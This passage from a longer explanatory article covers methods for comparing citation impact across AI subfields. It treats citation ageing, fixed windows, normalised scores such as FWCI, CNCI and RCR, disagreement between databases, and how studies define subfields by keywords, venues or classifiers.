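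These curves show what share of all references goes to papers of each age, not how many citations a paper gains each year. The yearly count also depends on the total number of references, which grows with the field. Suppose the papers from one year receive 10% of a field's references when they are two years old and 5% when they are six. If the field produces 100,000 references in the first of those years and 200,000 in the second, the papers gain 10,000 citations both times, even though their share has halved.

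This example is fairly realistic for machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan found growth in references at NeurIPS between 1987 and 2024 that amounts to a doubling about every four and a half years. If references to machine-learning papers also halve every four years, growth would cancel most of the decline. A typical AI paper's yearly citations may therefore peak well after its second year, or level off instead of falling. *Sic Transit Gloria Manuscriptum* (2015) found that older papers received a shrinking share of citations in several areas of computer science, including at ICML and NeurIPS, but the number of citations they received could still have held steady or risen. Growth may also help explain why *Scientific Impact of Graph-Based Approaches in Deep Learning Studies* (Turker and Tan, 2022) still found higher averages for older papers after dividing by age.

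*Forgotten Knowledge* found that highly cited papers go on gaining citations for much longer than others, so no single curve of citations by age fits every paper. Some years also produced unusually influential work, and a formula based only on age could not predict which ones. According to *Beyond Content* (2025), papers from 2017 have the most citations at NeurIPS and ICML, and papers from 2015 have the most at ICLR, even though older papers have had more time to gather them.

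### How quickly researchers stop citing older work

Machine-learning researchers cited much newer work in 2022 than in 2013. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined the references of about 300,000 papers in fifteen arXiv categories. The table gives the mean age of references in years for five of those categories.

| arXiv category | 2013 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
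| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Language | 10.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

The mean age fell by 30% in machine learning and 44% in language research, though it had almost stopped falling by the end. It rose in the two more mathematical categories. A rule that suits papers on algorithms could therefore be badly wrong for papers on language, even within computer science.

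Nguyen and Eger think that references became newer because AI moves quickly and its results soon go out of date. Growth could have the same effect without any change in how researchers choose references. If a field grows by a fraction g every year and researchers pick references at random from everything already published, the mean age of a reference is 1/g years, which is ten years with 10% growth and five years with 20%. The number of machine-learning papers on arXiv rose about twentyfold between 2013 and 2022, so growth could account for a large part of the fall in the age of references.

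Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, dispute that growth in the number of papers is directly responsible for the decline in citing older work. They compared 20 fields and found that the decline was largest in language research, at 12.8% from the peak, and in machine learning, at 5.5%. To allow for growth, they divided the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline in language research was still 10.4%. This result doesn't support their conclusion, because the number they divide by also increases as a field grows, which should make the decline steeper. Even if the calculation had behaved as they expected, it would not show how old the references would have been without growth.

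Reviewers may also encourage authors to cite new work. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers with more recent references received higher ratings for empirical novelty. But this may be because papers on new topics have little older work to cite.

The age of references can differ even between closely related topics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared three groups of papers on judging the output of language models. In papers from 2025, the average reference was 3.6 years old for work on reward models, which are trained to score a model's answers, 3.8 for work on using a language model as the judge, and 5.0 for work on evaluation metrics. References less than two years old made up 62%, 69% and 47% of all references, respectively. If the papers in each group mostly cite their own topic, a four-year-old paper on reward models is much further past its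 citation peak than a metrics paper of the same age.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that citations now arrive and fade faster. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences. The average time a paper took to reach 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, or from 8 citations a year to 13. However, this average excludes papers that had not yet reached 25 citations. A paper from 2005 could take ten years and still be included, while one from 2022 had to reach 25 within two or three, so some of the fall would have appeared even if citations had not sped up.

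In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models by counting the citing papers that used them in research. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and declined. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years for models from 2023. The data end in 2025 and exclude models whose use was still rising, so a 2023 model with a late peak could not have been in the sample. When Trišović required a longer period of observation to check for this, the trend became only slightly weaker. Researchers may keep citing a model as background after they stop using it, so total citations probably fade more slowly than use.

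### A worked example

Citation averages from Vrettas and Sanderson show how much citations per year still vary with a paper's age. For each publication year, they give the mean citations of papers at conferences with their top grade, A*. They do not say when they collected the counts, so the ages below are assumed.

| Cohort | Mean citations | Assumed age | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 16.9 | 5 | 3.38 |
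| 2008 | 12.0 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 2009 | 6.9 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 2010 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2011 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

Suppose two subfields publish only at these conferences, and their papers are typical of them. One has half its papers from 2007 and half from 2008, and the other has half from 2010 and half from 2011. The older subfield averages 14.5 citations per paper and the newer one 1.4, about a tenfold difference. Dividing by age narrows the gap to 3.2 and 0.8 citations per year, but the older subfield still seems to do four times as well, although the papers differ only in age.

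Different assumptions about age change the size of the gap but do not remove it. The averages would be 3.6 and 1.1 if every cohort were half a year younger, and 2.6 and 0.5 if every cohort were a year older.

The gap comes from the slow start. If we treat the cohorts as one group of papers at five ages, the group gains 0.3 citations in its first year, then 2.2, 4.4, 5.1 and 4.9. It gains about 5 a year in the fourth and fifth years, but its score at age five is only 3.4 because the average includes the early years.

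In other cases, dividing by age can correct too much. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) gives citation counts from May 2026 for the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems (BRACIS), a smaller AI conference. The median paper from 2015 had 6 citations and the median paper from 2020 had 4. Dividing by 11 and 6 years gives 0.55 and 0.67 citations per year, so the older papers have the higher median count but the lower yearly rate. Someone comparing subfields therefore cannot assume that the error left after dividing always favours the older one.

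### Choices that change the score

Two researchers can calculate citations per year from the same counts and get different results, for example if one measures age in whole years and the other in months. ICML 2018 took place in July and NeurIPS 2018 in December. At the end of 2019, subtracting the publication year gave an age of one year for papers from both, but the ICML papers had been out for almost 18 months and the NeurIPS papers for about 13. The difference hardly matters after ten years, but it could change the result of a comparison between recent papers.

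Citations per year depend on which publication date is used. Faster R-CNN had about 56,700 citations ten years after its NeurIPS presentation. This works out to about 5,670 a year from the conference date, 5,400 from the preprint six months earlier, and 6,670 from the journal version of June 2017. The effect is far larger for a new paper. If a preprint appears six months before the conference and the paper has 12 citations six months after the conference, its rate is 12 a year from the preprint date and 24 from the conference date.

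The preprint date is usually better for machine learning, because a paper can be cited from then on. Using the conference date gives an advantage to subfields whose authors post early, and to papers that several conferences rejected before one accepted them. A database may not record either date reliably. In the OpenAlex data that Li and colleagues used, Faster R-CNN is dated 2016, but NeurIPS published it in 2015. The paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, is dated 2017, but NeurIPS published it in 2014. In a count from 2024, the second error would make a ten-year-old paper appear seven years old and raise its citations per year by 43%.

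If age is the current year minus the publication year, papers published this year have an age of zero, and their citations per year are undefined. Adding a year to every age solves this, but it halves the score of a one-year-old paper and lowers that of a ten-year-old paper by only 9%. Measuring age in months avoids the zero but makes the scores of new papers very unstable, since three citations in the first month become 36 a year.

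Leaving out the newest papers is safer than dividing their citations by age, though it may exclude much of the work in a young subfield. At BRACIS, 128 of the 147 papers from 2025 (87%) had no citations in May 2026, compared with about 12% of papers at least three years old. The 2025 papers scored zero mostly because they had had little time to be cited.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average over papers or over the years since those papers were published. If the five A* cohorts were equally large, the mean of their scores would be 2.05 citations per year. Dividing their total citations by their total age would give 2.57, because older papers would carry more weight.

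Even without dividing by age, an average over papers can differ from an average over years. Vrettas and Sanderson report an average of 9.5 citations for A* conferences when every paper is weighted equally, and 7.72 when every year is. They attribute the gap to slightly uneven numbers of papers across the years, but the imbalance must have been more than slight. If the number of papers fell steadily from year to year, this gap would require about 2.4 times as many papers from 2007 as from 2011.

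### Fixed citation windows

Instead of dividing by age, researchers can use a fixed citation window, counting only the citations each paper receives within a set period after publication. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, gives the example of comparing papers from 2005 and 2010. If the count for the 2010 papers runs to the end of 2015, the count for the 2005 papers should stop at the end of 2010.

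Counting citations over a fixed period after publication does not require assuming a constant rate, because it compares papers at the same age. The invented paper at the start of this section has 20 citations in its first three years, whether somebody checks after three years or eight.

A fixed citation window excludes recent papers. If the window runs to the end of the fifth year after publication, a study at the end of 2026 could include nothing published after 2021. NeurIPS submissions have more than tripled since then, so the study would miss a large part of the field, including most research on today's language models. A one-year window would keep most of those papers but would mainly measure how quickly they attracted attention.

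Studies have reached different conclusions about how long a citation window should be. Waltman reports that Abramo and colleagues found two or three years sufficient for Italian papers in every science except mathematics, while Nederhof and colleagues argued that space research needs at least five. Wang (2013) compared early and later citations for all papers from 1980 in Web of Science and concluded that no length suits every purpose, because longer windows are more accurate and shorter ones give results sooner. None of this research was about machine learning. The length of the window can also reverse a result. In Chen and Konstan's data, conference papers led in citations after two years, but journal papers led after four.

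A short window can also hide differences between subfields. If one subfield's papers gain most of their citations in two years and another's take six, a two-year window will favour the first even if both end up with the same total. According to Waltman, Glänzel and colleagues found that papers that go almost unnoticed for many years before becoming well known are too rare to have much influence on averages.

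With windows based on calendar years, the month of publication again affects the count. Levitt and Thelwall, whose work Waltman also reviews, point out that papers published early in the year have a considerable advantage. In a window that covers the year of publication and the next two, a paper from the start of January has 36 months to gain citations, while one from the start of December has 25. Journals publish throughout the year, so the advantage partly averages out. A conference takes place at about the same time every year, so papers at NeurIPS, which is usually held in December, would always be at a disadvantage. Counting citations over a fixed number of months from each paper's publication date solves this, if the database has the dates.

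Papers from different years do not have an equal chance of being cited, even over the same number of years after publication, because reference lists have become much longer. Ten citations in the first three years would have been more unusual for a paper in the 1980s than for one today, but both papers would have the same three-year count.

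## Comparing a paper with others of its age and field

Unlike citations per year, a normalised citation score does not depend on citations arriving at a constant rate. It compares a paper with others that have had about the same time to gather citations. These comparison papers are its reference set. They normally come from the same year and field, and often share its document type, such as journal article, review or conference paper. If a paper has c citations and its reference set averages e, then

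normalised citation score = c ÷ e

A score of 1 means that the paper has the average number of citations for its reference set, and a score of 2 means that it has twice as many. The field matters because, according to Waltman, biochemistry papers average roughly ten times as many citations as mathematics papers, so a mathematics paper with 10 citations has done better for its field than a biochemistry paper with 25.

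The older of the two invented subfields that published only at A* conferences still seemed to do four times as well as the newer one after we divided by age. The score instead compares each paper with the A* papers of its own year, so a 2007 paper with 16.9 citations and a 2011 paper with 0.3 both score 1, and the gap disappears.

### Two ways to average

There are two common ways to score a group of n papers. The mean normalised citation score (MNCS) is the average of the papers' own scores:

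MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) ÷ n

The older method adds up the citations first and divides afterwards:

ratio of sums = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The two can disagree about whether a group is above or below average, as they do for these four invented papers.

| Paper | Citations (c) | Reference-set average (e) | c/e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2017 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
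| Computer vision, 2020 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Learning theory, 2022 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Learning theory, 2025 | 8 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Total | 54 | 70 | |

The MNCS is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is 50% above average. The ratio of sums is 54 ÷ 70 = 0.77, which is 23% below.

The Centre for Science and Technology Studies in Leiden used the ratio of sums as its main indicator for more than a decade before deciding to switch to the MNCS. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) points out that the ratio of sums is a weighted version of the MNCS. Each paper's weight is its expected number of citations, so the 2017 paper supplies 57% of the weight (40 ÷ 70) and the 2025 paper 3%, compared with 25% each in the MNCS.

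Each method therefore has a different weakness. If the 2025 paper had 4 citations instead of 8, the MNCS would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, while the ratio of sums would hardly change. If the 2017 paper had 60 citations instead of 30, the ratio of sums would rise from 0.77 to 1.2, while the MNCS would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.7.

The MNCS measures how well the papers were cited, on average, relative to their own reference sets. The ratio of sums compares the group's total citations with the total expected for its mix of papers. According to Waltman, most researchers now prefer the MNCS, and the two give similar results for countries and large institutions. The results may differ for a small research group or a very young subfield.

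### What the ready-made scores compare

Several organisations publish normalised scores, so most users never choose a reference set themselves. Elsevier's *What is Field-weighted Citation Impact (FWCI)* describes the Field-Weighted Citation Impact (FWCI) of Scopus papers, and OpenAlex's *Citations* describes a version with the same name. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, defines its Category Normalized Citation Impact (CNCI) in *Normalized Indicators*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR) for biomedical research.

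| Indicator | Comparison papers | Citations counted |
|---|---|---|
| FWCI (Scopus) | Same year, document type and journal category | Publication year and the next three |
| FWCI (OpenAlex) | Same year, document type and subfield, with journal and conference articles kept apart | Publication year and the next three |
| CNCI (Web of Science) | Same year, document type and subject area | All so far |
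| RCR (NIH) | Papers that later authors cited alongside it, adjusted to NIH-funded papers from the same year | All so far, per year |

The citation window matters most for papers that become popular late. If researchers start citing a 2015 paper heavily in 2021, its CNCI rises, because CNCI uses the accumulated citation count, as Clarivate's *Unlocking research collaboration* specifies. Its FWCI stays the same, because the window closed at the end of 2018. Neither metric corrects for the month of publication, so NeurIPS papers are again at a disadvantage.

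Many papers belong to more than one category. Elsevier's worked example in *Field-Weighted Citation Impact* includes a review with 108 citations that counts as both immunology, where similar reviews average 26.50, and parasitology, where they average 13.35. Elsevier divides 108 by the harmonic mean of the two averages, 17.76, to get a score of 6.08. Clarivate would calculate a score for each category (108 ÷ 26.50 = 4.08 and 108 ÷ 13.35 = 8.09) and average the two, which also gives 6.08.

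In the same example, a published correction lowers the group's score from 4.18 to 2.78. The group has three publications, with scores of 2.27, 6.08 and 0, and the correction is the third. Neither it nor its reference set has any citations, and Elsevier counts it as zero. OpenAlex leaves out types of document that nobody expects to be cited, and in mid-2026 about 68% of its records had a score.

Percentiles are an alternative to dividing by an average. A paper in the top 10% has more citations than at least 90% of its reference set. According to Elsevier's page, updated in June 2026, the percentile displayed in Scopus compares a paper with all others from its year, whatever their field. A paper in a heavily cited field can therefore have a high percentile in Scopus and an FWCI below 1, and an AI researcher who quotes only the percentile may be taking credit for citations that reflect the field's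 popularity. Maastricht University Library's *normalized citation indicators* differs from Elsevier's page, describing the percentiles in both Scopus and Clarivate's tools as based on papers of the same year, subject and document type. SciVal, Elsevier's analysis tool, offers both kinds of percentile.

### The Relative Citation Ratio and its critics

The RCR doesn't use subject categories. Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, define a paper's field as its co-citation network, which is every paper that appears in a reference list together with it. They calculate the score in four steps:

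1. Divide the paper's citations by the number of years since publication, leaving out the publication year.
2. Average the citation rates of the journals that published the papers in its co-citation network. This is the field rate.
3. Use papers from the same year with standard NIH grants to work out how many citations per year normally go with that field rate. This is the expected rate.
4. Divide the paper's own rate by the expected rate.

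Suppose a paper has 70 citations after five years, or 14 a year, and its field rate is 10. If NIH-funded papers from its year follow the line

expected rate = 1 + 0.6 × field rate

then the expected rate is 7 and the RCR is 2. The paper has twice as many citations as an NIH-funded paper in a similar field would normally have.

A paper's co-citation network represents its topic fairly well. In a test on 1,397 papers, Hutchins and colleagues found that a paper's title and abstract were more similar to those in its co-citation network than to those in its own journal. The network also changes as papers in new fields cite the paper, so citations from a heavily cited field could lower its RCR. Of more than 200,000 papers, only 0.2% had an RCR that fell by 0.1 or more between 2012 and 2014, but two years is a short time for a method to spread between fields.

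The main criticism came from Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*. They found that about 80% of the papers in a co-citation network appeared alongside the scored paper only once, and that most of these had little to do with its topic. They also objected to the journal rates, which cover only the first two years after publication. An old paper that researchers have stopped citing is therefore compared with the citation rate of much newer papers, so its score should fall. A new paper's score can instead be too high, because dividing its citations by one year rather than two doubles the RCR. A small difference in publication date can therefore change the score a great deal.

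Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017), in *Additional support for RCR*, replied that leaving out the papers co-cited only once changed field rates by at most 5%, but made the networks so small that the scores became unstable. They found that the scores of NIH-funded papers from 1991 stayed very steady from 1992 to 2014. They also argued that a score should fall when a paper's ideas go out of date. For new papers, they accepted part of the criticism. NIH's website now gives an RCR only to papers with at least five citations, and marks scores as provisional for the first 18 months.

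The reply is convincing about the stray papers, which add noise but seem to cause little bias, and fairly convincing about ageing in biomedicine. The expected rate comes from papers of the same year, so if citation rates fall at a similar pace for all NIH-funded papers, the effect largely cancels out. It would not cancel out for a field whose papers age faster, as those in much of machine learning seem to. The RCR is of limited use in machine learning anyway, because NIH calculates it for papers in PubMed, a biomedical database that leaves out most machine-learning conferences.

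### Conference papers and journal papers

Comparing papers only with others of the same document type can reverse their ranking. Suppose a conference paper has 20 citations and a journal paper from the same year and field has 40. Conference papers in the field average 5 citations and journal papers average 20. There are two conference papers for every journal paper, so the average for both types together is 10. The conference paper ranks higher when each is compared with its own type, at 4 times the average against the journal paper's 2, but the journal paper ranks higher when both are compared with the combined average, at 4 times against 2.

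| | Conference paper | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 20 | 40 |
| Average for its own type | 5 | 20 |
| Score with separate reference sets | 4 | 2 |
| Score with a shared reference set | 2 | 4 |

Both rows of scores are correct. The conference paper scores higher with separate sets because it stands out more among papers of its own type, while the journal paper scores higher with a shared set because it has more citations for its year and field. With a shared set, two papers of the same age and field always rank in the same order as their raw citation counts.

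Separate reference sets for conference and journal papers cannot show whether conference papers are cited more, because the average paper of each type scores 1 by design. The same applies to any other characteristic used to define the reference sets. Clarivate also offers a version of the CNCI that accounts for collaboration, because papers with international co-authors tend to have more citations (Clarivate, 2025). That version is useful for judging a country's papers given how much it collaborates, but not for finding out whether collaboration leads to more citations.

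Separate sets also favour papers from elite conferences, because the conference average includes so many minor venues. Rahm's 2008 figures for computer science give a rough idea of the effect. The top 100 conferences and the top 100 journals had nearly the same citations per paper, 7.3 and 7.5, but the averages for all conferences and all journals were 3.0 and 5.2. With separate sets, the average paper would score 2.4 at a top conference and 1.4 in a top journal, compared with 1.9 and 2.0 with a shared set.

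Some studies do not separate journal papers from conference papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), for example, divides a paper's citations by the average for all publications from the same field and year, using citation windows of three and ten years. OpenAlex does separate them (see the earlier table). A machine-learning conference paper could therefore score very differently under the two methods with the same citation count.

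Separate reference sets also depend on correct labels for publication type and year. When OpenAlex listed "Attention Is All You Need" as a 2025 preprint, the paper would have been compared with other 2025 preprints, and the four-year window would have excluded every citation from 2017 to 2024.

Errors in other records also matter because they change the average. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief" and found that OpenAlex classed 1,301 of the 1,751 results as articles, although most were probably editorials. Such items are rarely cited. If a reference set contains 100 papers that average 10 citations, adding 25 uncited editorials lowers the average to 8, and a paper with 20 citations goes from 2.0 to 2.5 times the average.

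### How broad the field should be

A category such as "artificial intelligence" contains areas with very different citation practices. If language-model papers average 20 citations and learning-theory papers average 5, a theory paper with 10 citations has twice the average for its area but may be below the average for AI as a whole. Waltman describes a similar problem in medicine, where van Eck and colleagues found large differences in citation practices within single categories.

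Databases also assign papers to fields differently. Web of Science and Scopus categorize whole journals, so a machine-learning paper in a biology journal may be classed as biology. OpenAlex classifies each paper by its own text, which avoids this mistake but can produce others.

Narrower categories are one remedy, but they can remove the difference a study is meant to measure. If deep learning and decision trees each have their own reference set, the average normalized citation score for each is exactly 1, so a study comparing them needs a set that contains both. Researchers whose work Waltman reviews argue that broad and narrow sets offer different viewpoints and can both be legitimate. This seems right as long as researchers state which one they used.

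Choosing a reference set is harder when a topic grows fast. Suppose two AI topics each produced 100 papers in 2022. In 2024 the first topic produces 200 papers and the second 100, and each 2024 paper cites ten 2022 papers on its own topic. The 2022 papers gain an average of 20 citations each on the first topic and 10 on the second. With a shared reference set, which averages 15, they score 1.33 and 0.67, although papers on both topics cite in the same way. Separate reference sets would remove this gap, but they would also hide a real achievement if the first topic grew because its 2022 papers were so useful.

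Another approach, citing-side normalisation, adjusts the citations instead of sorting the papers. It gives less weight to a citation from a paper with a long reference list, so that one of 50 references might count for 1/50 and one of 10 for 1/10. This needs no categories and corrects for the longer reference lists in machine learning, but not for growth in the number of papers. In the example, the first topic would still be ahead by two to one even if all the reference lists were equally long. Waltman reports conflicting findings on whether this method works better than ordinary reference sets.

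A large test raises doubts about whether adjusting for field helps. In *Is OpenAlex Suitable for Research Quality Evaluation*, Thelwall and Jiang (2025) compared 32 citation indicators with quality ratings that ChatGPT gave to 97,816 journal articles after reading their titles and abstracts. UK universities had submitted the articles to a national research assessment, and the indicators were calculated using data on 28.6 million articles. Within subject areas, raw citation counts agreed with the ratings about as well as the best normalised scores did when all years were combined, and better when each year was analysed separately. OpenAlex's four very broad domains worked better as reference sets than its 252 subfields or 4,516 topics.

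This suggests that most of the benefit comes from adjusting for age, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size implies. The main comparisons were within subject areas, which had already removed most of the differences between fields. When Thelwall and Jiang pooled all the areas, raw counts did best, but ChatGPT tends to give higher ratings in heavily cited fields, which would favour raw counts, so they warn against strong conclusions. Computer science was also one of four areas where results varied widely between indicators, and the sample contained no conference papers.

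### Skewed averages and new papers

A few highly cited papers can also raise the average of a reference set. The ICLR papers from 2014 to 2024 have a mean of 230 citations and a median of 35, so if they formed one set, the median paper would score only 0.15. A score below 1 is therefore normal and doesn't mean a paper has been ignored.

One answer is to shrink the large counts before averaging. Thelwall and Jiang tested a version that replaces each count c with ln(1 + c), where ln is the natural logarithm. Among the five invented papers with 0, 2, 3, 5 and 190 citations, the paper with 5 ranks second but scores only 0.13 with ordinary averages. With logarithms it scores 0.94, and the top paper's score falls from 4.75 to 2.76. In Thelwall and Jiang's test, however, the logarithmic version agreed less well with the quality ratings than the ordinary one.

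Percentiles also limit the influence of a few famous papers, so they are better when one paper's success should not decide the result for a whole group. But they don't show how far ahead those papers are. A paper with 56,700 citations may be in the same top 1% as one with 1,000. An average is better if the size of that lead matters.

Both methods are difficult to apply to new papers. Only 19 of the 147 papers from BRACIS 2025 had any citations in May 2026. If those 19 had one citation each, the average across all 147 would be 0.13, so a paper with one citation would score 7.7. It would also be impossible to pick out the top 10%, because the 19 tied papers make up 13% of the total.

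The usual solution is to set minimum requirements for reference sets. Scheidsteger, Haunschild and Bornmann (2025), in *How similar are field-normalized citation impact scores obtained from OpenAlex*, used only sets with at least ten papers and an average of at least one citation per paper. This rule would exclude the BRACIS papers until they had more citations. It makes scores more stable, but papers in a new subfield may go unscored for years.

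### Agreement between databases

An incomplete database doesn't change a paper's normalised score if it misses the same share of citations for the paper and for its reference set. If a paper has 40 citations and its reference set averages 20, the paper scores 2. A database that misses 40% of the citations in each case would record 24 and 12, and the score would still be 2.

In computer science, databases have often missed more citations to conference papers than to journal papers. Suppose a conference paper and a journal paper each have 40 citations, both types average 20, and the reference set contains equal numbers of each. If a database misses 60% of citations to conference papers and 20% of citations to journal papers, it records 16 and 32 citations for the two papers, and the shared average is 12. Both papers should score 2, but the conference paper scores 1.3 and the journal paper 2.7.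 Separate reference sets for the two types would restore both scores to 2, which is a good reason to use them with a database that handles conferences badly. They do not correct for losses that vary greatly between papers of the same type.

Scheidsteger and colleagues calculated and compared scores for nearly 335,000 papers in Web of Science, Scopus, OpenAlex and Dimensions, another commercial database. The papers came from 48 German universities and were published between 2013 and 2017. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 only if the scores from two databases are identical, and falls if one database's scores are consistently higher.

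| Databases | Agreement, single papers | Agreement, university averages | Rank correlation, university averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science and Scopus | 0.758 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Web of Science and Dimensions | 0.771 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Web of Science and OpenAlex | 0.678 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Scopus and Dimensions | 0.855 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Scopus and OpenAlex | 0.785 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Dimensions and OpenAlex | 0.876 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

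The universities ranked in much the same order in each database, but their scores were very different. Every university had its lowest average score in Web of Science, followed by Scopus, Dimensions and OpenAlex. Larger databases record more citations to each paper, which raises c, and include more rarely cited papers, which lowers e. The average journal article had 14.8 citations in Web of Science and 12.9 in Scopus, so an article with the same count in both would score about 15% higher in Scopus. The averages for reviews were 35.5 and 23.7, so a review with the same count in both would score about 50% higher in Scopus.

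This upward shift affects agreement on universities' scores much more than agreement on papers' scores. Papers' scores vary so widely that a modest shift hardly matters, but university averages lie close together. A university that reports its OpenAlex score next to a rival's Web of Science score could look better only because of the shift.

Individual universities can also rank very differently across databases even when the overall rank correlation is high. Hannover ranked 22nd in Web of Science and 41st in Dimensions. At Mainz, agreement between OpenAlex and Web of Science on individual papers was 0.18, and removing three papers raised it to 0.7.

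All of these papers came from journals in Web of Science, and the OpenAlex data date from February 2022, before OpenAlex changed its subject categories. Agreement could well be lower for machine-learning conference papers, because their records have missing links and wrong labels. An earlier study by the same group found good agreement between Web of Science and Microsoft's old database, but it covered only one computer science institute.

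Raw citation counts also differ between databases. *The Science Data Lake* (2026) compared the counts for about 121 million papers in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and SciSciNet, a dataset for research on science. The correlations between the databases ranged from 0.76 to 0.87, and one paper had 257,887 citations in Semantic Scholar and none in OpenAlex. Dividing that paper's OpenAlex count by the average of a reference set would give a score of zero, whichever set was used.

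Databases can assign the same paper to different years. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, note that OpenAlex generally uses the year when a paper first appeared online, while Scopus uses the year of the formal issue. An article that appears online in November 2024 and in an issue in March 2025 would then belong to the 2024 reference set in OpenAlex and the 2025 set in Scopus. In Scopus it would be compared with newer papers, and its citation window would close a year later.

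## How studies decide which papers belong to a subfield

A study that compares citations between two subfields must first decide which papers belong to each. Deep learning, computer vision and classical machine learning overlap. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, points out that AI also depends on methods from statistics, optimisation and neuroscience. Researchers define subfields by keywords, by venues, or with software that classifies papers by their text or citation links. Two studies can therefore use the same subfield name for very different sets of papers.

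Two measures describe how well a method works:

precision = correctly selected papers ÷ all selected papers

recall = correctly selected papers ÷ all papers that belong

If a subfield has 1,000 papers and a search returns 800, of which 600 belong, the search has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Low precision means that many of the results are from outside the subfield, and low recall means that the search missed many papers that belong.

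Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, measured both for AI as a whole. They tested three methods on 4,000 articles that two computer science students had labelled by hand.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science's category for AI | 93.4% | 32.5% |
| Long list of keywords | 98.0% | 66.9% |
| Text classifier | 91.5% | 97.3% |

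The classifier had an advantage because it learned from the same students' labels, while other researchers had written the keyword list based on their own idea of AI. The classifier's precision also depends on the share of articles that are about AI, which Lu and colleagues set at half of the 4,000. If only one in five were about AI, the same error rates would give a precision of about 73%, because there would be more unrelated articles to select by mistake.

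### Keywords

A keyword search selects papers whose title, abstract or keyword list contains certain phrases. A search that uses only a few phrases misses papers that name only a specific method. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) notes that a paper on random forests, which combine many decision trees, may never mention "artificial intelligence".

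Adding method names to a search finds more papers but also brings in unrelated ones. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) found psychology papers among its results for "transfer learning", which in psychology refers to how people learn. It also warns about "logistic regression", a statistical method that many sciences use. English search terms can also miss papers in other languages. A Scopus search for "machine learning" returned 4,365 articles from China, while a search for the Mandarin term in a Chinese database returned 10,733.

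Even a precise search may return different kinds of papers than a reader expects. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) checked 100 papers selected by its list of AI phrases. Only 14 belonged to core AI fields, 69 applied AI to something else, and 17 were mistakes. The study counted the applications as correct, which gives a precision of 83%, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could easily be anywhere from 76% to 90%. It estimated recall at 87% using papers from arXiv's AI and machine-learning categories. That estimate is a poor guide to how many applied papers the search missed, even though most of the papers it found were applied.

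### Venues

A study can instead take every paper from a set of conferences or journals. This method is easy to repeat and doesn't depend on the words used in the papers. But it includes off-topic papers from the chosen venues and leaves out relevant work published elsewhere.

Web of Science assigns papers to its AI category by journal. Lu and colleagues found that the category included articles on chemometrics (the statistical analysis of chemical data) and human-machine interfaces that their labellers did not consider AI. It also missed two-thirds of AI articles, which was a far bigger problem. They searched only journal indexes, so their figures don't measure how well a list of conferences would work. A list of language conferences would still miss the papers that language specialists send to NeurIPS or ICML.

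Defining a subfield by its venues also ties it to a factor that affects citations. If "machine learning" means papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, no comparison within that data can separate the subfield's effect on citations from the conferences' effect.

### Classification by text

A text classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples which papers belong to a subfield. It can recognise a relevant paper even if the paper lacks a particular phrase, but it reproduces the judgements in those labels, including any mistakes.

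Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to find natural-science research that uses AI. The model selected 310,957 of 41.3 million papers, and these had almost twice as many citations per year as the others. The most common methods in the selected papers included principal component analysis, a statistical technique that summarises data and long predates modern AI. The citation gap therefore applies to a much broader group of papers than those using deep learning.

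The classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 when compared with experts' labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. Even rare mistakes matter when so few papers belong to the subfield. If the classifier wrongly selected one in every 1,000 unrelated papers, it would include about 41,000 of them, or 13% of all the papers it selected.

Classifiers can differ in whether they count only papers that use AI or also papers about it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared its own classifier with the one from Hao and colleagues. The two agreed on more than 99% of the papers without AI, but the new classifier rejected 20% of those the older one had labelled as AI, partly because the older one also accepted papers about AI, such as work on how to regulate it.

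Some databases label papers by subject. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses an OECD definition based on OpenAlex's subject tags. Under this definition, a paper on vision or language counts only if it is also tagged as AI or machine learning. This excludes some unrelated work, but it could also exclude many ordinary vision papers.

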